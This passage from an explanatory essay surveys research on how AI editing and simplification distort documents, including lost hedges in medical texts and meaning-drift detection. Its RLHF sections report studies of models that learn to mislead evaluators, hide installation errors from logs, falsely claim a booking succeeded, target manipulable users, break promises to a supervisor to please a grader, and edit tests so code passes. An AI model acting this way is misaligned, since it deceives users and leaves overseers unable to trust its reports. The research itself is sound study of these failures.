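The comparison is weak because participants were given access to the model at random but chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The finding on satisfaction has the same problem. Still, these were fluent readers who accepted the essay even though they could see that it did not sound like them.

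### What builds up over repeated edits

When a person asks a model to correct a letter, then shorten it, then make it more polite, the letter goes through the model three times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of such requests. Its test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

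A complicated edit is hard to mark without a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing edits that a second instruction can undo. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one, in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original document. Each *round trip* counts as two steps, so ten in a row make twenty.

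The score after *k* steps is RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*), where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version after *k*/2 round trips, and sim measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Each field has its own similarity measure. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The score therefore tests content better than a general comparison of words does.

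All 19 models lost content. After twenty steps they had lost about half of it on average, and the best three had lost about a quarter. The last column shows how much content would have remained if every round trip had removed the same share as the first.

| Model | Kept after 2 steps | Kept after 20 steps | Constant-loss prediction for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
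| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prediction is 0.968^10, or about 0.72. The model did better than that because its losses slowed. Between steps 16 and 20, its score fell only from 81.2% to 80.9%.

One possible reason is that the damage was uneven. In an extreme case, nine documents in ten would lose nothing, and the tenth would keep only 68% of its content on each round trip. The average would be 96.8% after one round trip, as for Gemini, but still about 90% after ten, because the other nine documents would be intact. This would fit Laban and colleagues' description of the errors as sparse but severe. Another possible reason is that most documents had fewer than ten edits available, so the edits repeated, and by then the content most easily lost may already have gone.

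The tenant's request is much easier than these tasks, which involve documents several pages long, distracting files on related topics, and extensive changes to the text. The score also covers two edits at a time, one in each direction. If both lose equally, a single edit by Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps about 98.4% of the content. But ordinary language was among the models' weaker areas, and Python code was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% after twenty steps.

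Later models tend to do better. After twenty steps, GPT 5 kept 48.3%, GPT 5.1 kept 60.5%, GPT 5.2 kept 66.1% and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and probably lose less. A good score on a single edit does not guarantee a good score after many. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept almost the same amount after two steps (91.5% and 91.1%), but after twenty GPT 5 kept 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64.1%.

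Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, so that they could change only the relevant parts of a document instead of writing it all out again. The models did worse with the tools, by 6 percentage points on average. They had more text to process, and they often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. This is discouraging for complicated edits, but it doesn't settle whether avoiding a full rewrite would help with simple ones. If software lets a model replace "isnt" with "isn't" and change nothing else, the model cannot change "might" to "will".

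### Lost hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that limits the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "might", "possibly" or "the results suggest". *Epistemic erosion* is the loss of hedges as a text passes through a model. It matters most when the reader will act on the text. Much of the evidence comes from medicine.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which sentence in each pair expressed more certainty, without knowing which was the original. In one case, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

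Simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences. When the models rewrote X-ray sentences in plain language for patients, they changed the certainty of 12.5% to 27%. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when writing for patients than when simply paraphrasing, and the fifth did so no more often. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the X-ray sentences.

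These percentages include slight changes, so a figure of 40% does not mean that 40% of the sentences would mislead someone. People often disagree about slight changes. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was low (0.25, where 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable judge of a fuzzy quality.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, nearly all of the change came in the first round.

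Belem and colleagues then told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty. On the scientific paraphrases, these instructions mostly removed the bias, making increases and decreases about equally common, but only reduced the share of changed sentences from 50.6% to 40.1%. *Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing* reports a similar failure in three edits that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, made to a passage by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Although it covers only one passage, its result is consistent with the larger experiment's finding that asking models to preserve the meaning helps only in part.

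Using a larger model does not reliably lower the rate either. When the models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports, the rate was 74.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher for GPT-5.4 than for the small GPT-5.4 nano.

Summaries can lose the limits on a claim in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models and warn that summaries may leave out details that limit a study's conclusions. A trial in 40 older men with mild asthma might become a statement about people with asthma. The summary can be true of the trial and still mislead a reader to whom the trial does not apply. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that this kind of generalisation can look harmless, or even helpful, until someone notices that the meaning has changed.

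### How often whole medical texts lose their doubts

Patients usually ask for help with a whole letter, and estimates for whole documents differ widely. Belem and colleagues also had their five models rewrite complete X-ray reports, and found that certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences they could match with the original. They had not tested this version of their method against human judgement to the same standard, and they did not count a missing sentence as a change.

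In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) report far more damage. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 phrases showing how certain the writer was about a medical finding, such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of pneumonia". Three models then rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. Only 33% to 48% of the findings appeared in the new versions. Of those that did, 34% to 39% kept their original level of certainty, and 43% to 45% became definite statements. Additional hedging was rare, at 2% or less.

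An instruction to preserve uncertainty helped somewhat, but between 34% and 40% of the surviving findings still became definite. Lack of understanding does not seem to be the main obstacle. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level from five options 78% of the time.

Their rates are probably too high to apply to hedges in general. They chose documents with several levels of certainty, and about a third of the marked phrases were plain denials, not hedges. They also used software to look for each finding by its wording or by a standard medical concept, so it could count an unusual plain-language phrase as an omission. Two reviewers found that the original marking was right about 82% of the time. These limitations don't easily explain why far more distortions went towards certainty than away from it, and Belem and colleagues, using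 a different method, found the same tendency in most models.

A rewritten text can be longer than the original and still leave out some of its content. For *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways. The summaries lost 51.4% of the medical terms, though some loss is expected in a summary. The reports rewritten in a standard format lost 26.8% of the terms, even though they were on average 4.6 times as long as the originals. Among the 94 reports that contained hedges, the standard versions lost 32.3% of the hedges and the summaries lost 43.7%. These counts depend on fixed lists of expressions and on software that recognises medical terms, so a good paraphrase could count as a loss. Even so, someone who cannot compare the two texts closely should not assume that a long, detailed version is complete.

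### Easier to read, or just shorter

Simplification is especially likely to remove hedges, conditions and exceptions, because they make sentences longer. The Gunning Fog index, a common readability formula, adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. The result, which rises with sentence length, is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs. Here are three invented versions of a notice to the tenant.

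| Version | Fog index |
|---|---|
| You may lose your deposit if you do not reply by 3 March, unless you have asked us for more time. | 10.3 |
| Reply by 3 March. If you do not, you will lose your deposit. | 5.7 |
| Reply by 3 March, or ask us for more time. If you do neither, you may lose your deposit. | 5.9 |

The second version turns a possible loss into a certain one and leaves out the option of asking for more time, so a tenant who needs another week might give up on the deposit. The third version is almost as easy to read by this measure and keeps all the information. Faithful simplification is often possible, but readability scores don't measure faithfulness, so an assistant that aims only for a low score has a slight incentive to drop the exception.

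*The ethics of simplification* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote radiology reports at 17 levels, from the first year of American schooling to university. Radiologists helped assess accuracy, which held steady from grade 13 down to grade 11, then fell significantly. At grade 7 (about age 12), 20% of the reports contained inaccuracies that could have changed how doctors managed the patient's care. Omissions were one of the main causes.

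Many patients need a text at least that simple. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, reports that the American Medical Association recommends writing for patients at a grade 6 level. It found that models consistently improved readability scores but struggled to reach that level. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and current models may stay accurate at lower grade levels. But if accuracy generally falls as the text gets simpler, the readers who need the most simplification receive the least reliable versions.

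Simplifying a long document one segment at a time may reduce omissions without reducing other errors. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts judged simplified versions of the notes that patients receive when they leave hospital. The experts agreed that the result was complete in 78% of their ratings when the model worked on the full text at once, and in 92% when it worked in segments. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and agreement that the text was correct fell slightly, from 85% to 80%. In more than one rating in ten under either method, the experts did not agree that the result was harmless.

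Patients can still gain a great deal from simplification. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on clinic letters, describes a study in which ChatGPT rewrote doctors' letters for readers of average ability in the UK. Fifteen patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 with the new letters and 2.61 with the originals. The new letters were only about one school year easier to read by the Fog index, but all fifteen representatives preferred them. The ratings are good evidence that the letters felt clearer, but they don't show whether the meaning was preserved, since losing a "possibly" or an "unless" might also make a letter feel clearer.

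## Why training on human approval can reward errors that people miss

Developers train assistants on people's ratings, so the errors that people miss today can affect how later assistants behave. For example, if a reader rates a letter more highly because it leaves out a necessary "possibly", and a developer trains a model on that rating, the model becomes slightly more likely to leave out such words in future.

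### From ratings to a learned reward

Developers commonly turn a language model into an assistant through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The standard version has three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%.
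3. The assistant answers many requests, and the developer adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true quality, which is what the developer wants, from human ratings, which come from people with limited time and knowledge, and from the learned reward, which is a reward model's prediction of those ratings. In the tenant's case, true quality depends on whether the letter still contains "might". Someone who overlooks the change gives the letter a high rating, and a reward model trained on many such ratings gives similar letters high scores. Training directly raises the learned reward, and true quality improves only to the extent that the two agree.

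Raters' mistakes do less harm if they are random, because they partly cancel out. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. A letter with "might" and the same letter with "will" are probably a close pair for most raters, and if they all overlook the change, their mistakes do not cancel out.

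A developer may not see the damage. When Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half the pairs, so that the choices carried no information overall, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking one at random. But the scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

### When approval rewards silence

A small model with invented numbers shows how the detection rate matters. A careful assistant gets a share *q*₁ of letters right and mentions its doubts. Mentioning them lowers its approval by *h*, because doubts take time to read and can make an assistant look less capable. A silent assistant gets a smaller share, *q*₂, right and mentions no doubts. Raters notice a share *d* of either assistant's errors and disapprove of the answers in which they notice one.

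The careful assistant's approval is then 1 − *d*(1 − *q*₁) − *h*, and the silent assistant's is 1 − *d*(1 − *q*₂). Subtracting the second from the first gives *d*(*q*₁ − *q*₂) − *h*, so the careful assistant gets more approval only if *d* is greater than *h*/(*q*₁ − *q*₂). With *q*₁ = 0.90, *q*₂ = 0.80 and *h* = 0.05, *d* must be greater than 0.5.

| Share of errors that raters notice | Approval of the careful assistant | Approval of the silent assistant |
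|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 94% | 98% |

Raters who notice only 10% of errors prefer the assistant that makes twice as many errors as the other. They also approve of both assistants more than raters who notice more errors do, so a developer who looks only at approval would see no problem. If the careful assistant's lead in accuracy were smaller than *h*, even raters who noticed every error would prefer silence.

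This model rests on the assumption that voicing a doubt does not help raters find errors. If it does, the careful assistant can lose even more approval. Suppose raters notice 60% of the silent assistant's errors but 90% of the careful one's, because it points to the doubtful places. The silent assistant then wins by 88% to 86%, although 60% is above the threshold. But some raters may value an honest warning, which would make *h* smaller or even negative.

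*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much training on user satisfaction can reduce an assistant's willingness to admit uncertainty. The assistant it tested, based on the small model Llama 3 8B, advised shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. Before this training, when its information did not show whether the cheapest product had the feature, the assistant admitted this in 62.3% of cases and claimed in 20.9% that the product had it. After training on shoppers' immediate satisfaction, the admissions fell to 9.7% and the claims rose to 84.5%. Further tests suggested that the model could still identify the facts almost as well as before but was less likely to report them. Another language model simulated the shoppers who supplied the training ratings, so the experiment does not measure how much real people dislike doubt.

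### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a rater who judges an assistant's work from incomplete evidence, such as a log of what it did on a computer. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore learns the rater's estimate of the work's value and trains the assistant to maximise the average of that estimate, rather than the average true value, which is what the developer wanted.

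The rater overestimates the work by max(0, *G*obs − *G*) and underestimates it by max(0, *G* − *G*obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these two errors to define two failures, both by comparison with the assistant that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the assistant more, and it looks better to them.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the assistant less, but its work is worse.

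They prove that if the assistant raters approve of most is not the truly best one, it must show at least one of these failures. It looks better than the best assistant but does worse, so the gap between its apparent and real value is larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if raters overestimate the assistant more or underestimate it less, which are the two failures.

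In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an assistant tries to install software called CUDA. If the installation fails, an error message normally appears in the log, and the rater marks the assistant down. The assistant can add a command that hides the message. The rater then sees nothing about CUDA and has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training rewards the assistant for hiding the message.

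In the example of overjustification, another package, NumPy, leaves no message in the log when it installs correctly. The assistant can produce a long report instead, which the rater would rather not read. A rater who suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job will still prefer the report, so the assistant learns to write it. By contrast, in simulations with a very trusting rater, who took an empty log as a sign of success, the assistant learned to skip the installation.

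Both failures probably have counterparts in the tenant's letter. An assistant that changes "might" to "will" but reports only the new apostrophe makes its work look better than it is. An assistant that explains every comma to a slow reader may win approval for thoroughness while wasting the reader's time. The proof does not fit this case exactly, because the tenant has the whole letter on the screen. A word the tenant does not take in affects the rating much as a hidden one would, but the proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and a reader may catch a change one day and miss it the next.

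A developer could try to correct for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary training failed. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them, one by luck. To use this method, the developer has to know what each rater would believe after seeing each possible log. Even then, if two outcomes always look alike to a rater, the developer cannot learn which one the rater would prefer, however many comparisons are collected.

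### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested with real people whether RLHF widens the gap between approval and correctness. They used two models of about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. Llama 2 chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs.

For the questions, the researchers trained the model with one of two reward models, one based on chatbot users' general preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest of many tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money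 for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and for the model trained on general preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points. The share of wrong answers accepted is 1 − *d*, so the evaluators' detection rate for that model's answers fell from about 53% to 30%. The small approval model above treats *d* as fixed, but here training seemed to lower it. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Programs written after training were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed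 every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators still made an effort, spending slightly longer on these programs, at 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models did not see the passages at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct.

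Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general preferences, but they used the full passages and a newer model (Llama 3.1), and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or other details as well as on the cuts. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models, even though they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information.

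This dispute matters less for people who cannot check an answer than for ordinary raters. A reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as a user who cannot read the original of a translation. The experiment is weak evidence about training with well-informed raters, but it may be stronger evidence about training on the approval of people who lack the source. The comparison is imperfect, because the model being trained usually lacked the necessary part of the passage too, whereas an assistant correcting a letter has the whole letter.

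The evaluators were also fluent readers working under a time limit. More time might have helped them, and people who read with difficulty might have accepted even more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested neither possibility.

### Learning which users are easy to please

A model in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. But a conversation can reveal a lot about a user, and some developers are interested in training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of training, with language models playing the users.

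In one scenario that Williams and colleagues tested, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking system returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the assistant more often steered users in subtler ways, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

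Researchers trained an assistant on approval from simulated therapy users, only 2% of whom were likely to reward it for encouraging harmful habits. The assistant learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. It told them apart by details of their background and character, and the effect persisted even when those details did not describe the users as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained assistant and the original model.

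The approval model helps explain how training can reward errors even when few users are likely to miss them. Suppose 98% of users notice 90% of errors and the other 2% notice only 10%. An assistant gets the most approval by voicing doubts to the 98% and staying silent with the 2%. Its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.8%, which a developer could easily overlook, but the 2% receive twice as many errors.

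An assistant could, in principle, use misspellings or simple English in a request to identify users who are unlikely to notice errors. The models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment already served some users less accurately, but the experiment did not establish why. Williams and colleagues did not simulate people with reading difficulties and used no real users, so it remains unknown whether training on thumbs-up ratings would make assistants less accurate for users who are unlikely to notice errors.

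Real systems have shown milder versions of the problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Chandna and colleagues criticize the earlier experiment but accept that training on user feedback has given released systems an incentive to mislead.

### When a model sides with its grader

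A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whatever its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

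The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the model had learned about its grader made a much larger difference late in training. The pattern was similar in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

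These results come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, without the safety training a released assistant would have had, so they do not show that writing assistants behave this way. But a writing assistant that did tailor its work to its grader might take great care over spelling, which graders can easily check, and much less care over preserving a "might" from the original, which they rarely check.

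### Better sources of reward

The most obvious remedy is to use expert raters, who notice more errors. In the approval model, raters who notice 90% of errors favour the careful assistant. Developers can also give raters software to help them and test the arrangement by sandwiching.

Paid raters do not always read carefully. Wu asked 50 paid online raters to choose the better of two answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps. This tests memory for a choice more than skill at finding errors, but it suggests that many raters remember little of what they have just read.

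Experts are also expensive. A lie detector, a program that looks for signs of deception in a model's answers, can save their time by selecting which answers they should review. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that with a detector that caught 99% of deceptive answers, undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. But a lie detector might miss a change of meaning that the model made by accident. AI raters are cheaper still, but when Wu explicitly pressured AI judges to give up their earlier preferences, the typical judge did so in 91.4% of cases.

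Where software can check an answer, the reward does not have to depend on human approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness, its answers became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues describe two models that learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded them for writing programs that passed. When a model corrects a user's letter, software could check that names, dates and sums stay the same, but a reward for keeping the user's words would also favour leaving "isnt" uncorrected.

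A third option is to wait for the result before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated shoppers, who scored −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at a good price. When shoppers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero. When they saw the simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the assistant, training raised both. The assistant could no longer gain by raising false hopes, because its promises did not affect the simulated outcome. In an online study, the method also improved real people's choices and satisfaction.

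Delayed ratings work for a television because the buyer can see at home whether it has the promised resolution. Economists use the term *credence goods* for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. A driver who pays for a new gearbox and gets home safely still does not know whether the old one would have lasted. Second opinions, licences and legal liability offer buyers some protection, but their own satisfaction is weak evidence of quality. A corrected letter can be a credence good too. If the landlord advertises the flat, the tenant may assume that the landlord had wanted a new tenant all along, and might still give the assistant a good rating a month later. A delayed rating would help here only if the rater could see that the landlord advertised the flat because the letter said "I will move out".

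## Detecting a change of meaning automatically

Software can compare the edited letter with the original even when neither the tenant nor a paid rater notices the change to "will". The assistant has both versions, so it could run this check before returning the letter. The check has to flag changed commitments but not harmless corrections, since a check that flagged every edit would be useless.

### Comparing the words

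A *diff* is a program that lists the words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. For the tenant's letter, it finds three replacements: "will" for "might", "because" for "if", and "has not been" for "isnt". A diff lists every changed word but doesn't show which changes matter.

For a spelling request, a simple rule might be enough. The software could accept only changes that look like spelling corrections and undo the rest. That would block all three changes here, but it would miss a change from "not" to "now", which is only one letter and can turn a refusal into an agreement.

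Simplification is harder to check, because a faithful simplification may change nearly every word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the originals, while faithful full rewrites had only about 0.06. The tenant's letter shows the same pattern. The assistant's version has an overlap of 0.50 with the original, while "Unless someone repairs the damp, I may leave in March", which keeps the meaning, has 0.31.

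### Embedding similarity

Embeddings, the map-like positions that Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure shifts in essays, should in principle depend less on wording. Each embedding is a list of numbers, and software usually compares two of them by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them: cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The score is 1 when both point the same way. A check approves the edit if the score is above a cutoff.

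Frias tested a working system of this kind, with a cutoff of 0.60, on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it approved all of them. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and it scored 0.96. A higher cutoff would not have helped much, because the harmful edits scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. In one of the two sets of texts, every change from "must" to "should" scored as closer to the original than any faithful rewrite. The system would probably also approve the change between "might" and "will" in the tenant's case.

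Length makes this worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about funding that differ only in "may" and "may very well" and have a similarity score of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Laban and colleagues, in their work on repeated edits, also found that general similarity scores miss fine changes.

Frias's sets of texts were small, and only one person labelled them. Some other encoders also did much better. With the amount of rewording held equal, the best two ranked a paraphrase above a reversal about 79% to 90% of the time. But no single cutoff worked well for both light and heavy rewording.

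### Entailment in both directions

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither.

The direction of the test matters when an edit changes "I might move out" to "I will move out". The edit entails the original, at least in logic, so a test from the edit to the original would find nothing wrong. The test from the original to the edit fails, because a tenant who might leave has not said that they will. A failure from original to edit means that the edit has added or strengthened something, while a failure from edit to original means that it has lost or weakened something.

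*Right at My Level* (2026), which describes a system for simplifying texts for language learners, scores each pair of matching sentences 1 if each entails the other, 0.5 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does. It then averages the scores. Changing only "might" to "will" should score 0.5. But if the other 39 sentences of a 40-sentence notice score 1, the average is still 0.9875, so the lowest score would be a better safety check.

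Many models also reason badly about words such as "might" and "probably". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions such as whether someone who "might" be at a party will probably be there. The models were right 44.7% of the time on inferences from "might" to "probably", which is worse than guessing, and 68.3% of the time on inferences from "probably" to "certain". These averages understate what a good model can do, because they include many small models, which mostly answered without reasoning first, and because half of the questions were worded negatively, such as "Is it false that…?". Gemma 4 31B was right on about 98% of the positively worded questions across the whole test.

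Results on one set of texts may not carry over to another. An entailment model that Frias tried scored 0.831 on one set but 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session, where 0.5 is chance. The second set had only 40 edits, so the true score there could plausibly be from 0.36 to 0.71.

### Answering the same questions from both texts

If two texts make the same commitments, a reader should be able to answer the same questions from either. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates this idea for translations. One model extracts simple facts from the original sentence, and an entailment model removes any that do not follow from it. Another model writes questions about the remaining facts, then answers them twice, once from the original and once from a backtranslation. The software scores how closely the answers agree. For an edit in the same language, the second set of answers can come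 directly from the edited text.

Whether a change is detected depends on the questions. "When might the tenant leave?" gives "March" from both letters, but "Has the tenant decided to leave?" gives "no" from the original and "yes" from the edit. AskQE generated about three questions per sentence, most often about quantities and definitions, and it had difficulty detecting edits that changed only the intensity of a word, such as "small" to "very small".

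Scoring answers by word overlap can also hide a difference. "Might move out in March" and "will move out in March" share four words out of five, so they score 0.8. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) the model tended to write only questions with the answer "yes". A check for meaning drift also needs questions from both texts, because questions taken only from the summary, as in that system, cannot cover anything the summary left out.

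Ki and colleagues simulated the decision to accept or reject biomedical translations. AskQE's best version matched professional translators' error ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best other measure. AskQE is useful, but it still gets about one decision in four wrong.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A *model judge* is a language model that receives both texts and an instruction, and returns a verdict with a reason. It needs no cutoff or prepared questions, but it may accept two texts as equivalent when they share only a general message. Both versions of the tenant's letter concern damp and moving out in March, so a lenient judge could approve the change.

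Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how often judges are too lenient. The study planted one change in each of 80 English passages. Forty changes affected certainty, 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged each passage in three conditions:

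- *Bare edit*: only the planted words differed from the original.
- *Rewrite*: Gemma 4 31B had also reworded the surrounding prose, but kept the sentence with the planted change word for word.
- *Checklist*: the judge saw the same rewrite, with an added instruction to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and whether something was possible or necessary. It had to reject changes of certainty even if the gist matched.

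A good judge would have rejected all of these passages. The table shows how many of them each judge approved, out of those for which it returned a usable verdict.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
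| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

On passages with a verdict in both conditions, the rate of false approval rose when the surrounding prose was reworded, by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist then lowered the rate by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No passage changed in the opposite direction in either comparison.

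Some judges noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the edit replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, calling the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change of frequency, so in this case at least, the judge needed a stricter standard more than a better ability to notice changes.

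This is a small study by one author, with one rewriting model and passages chosen to make the changes clear. None of the judges was among the strongest models of the time. Only three of the eight comparisons met all the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for complete data and reliable controls, although the 36 missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any difference. A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 might also have changed the meaning in another way, so a judge using the checklist may sometimes have rejected a passage for that other change.

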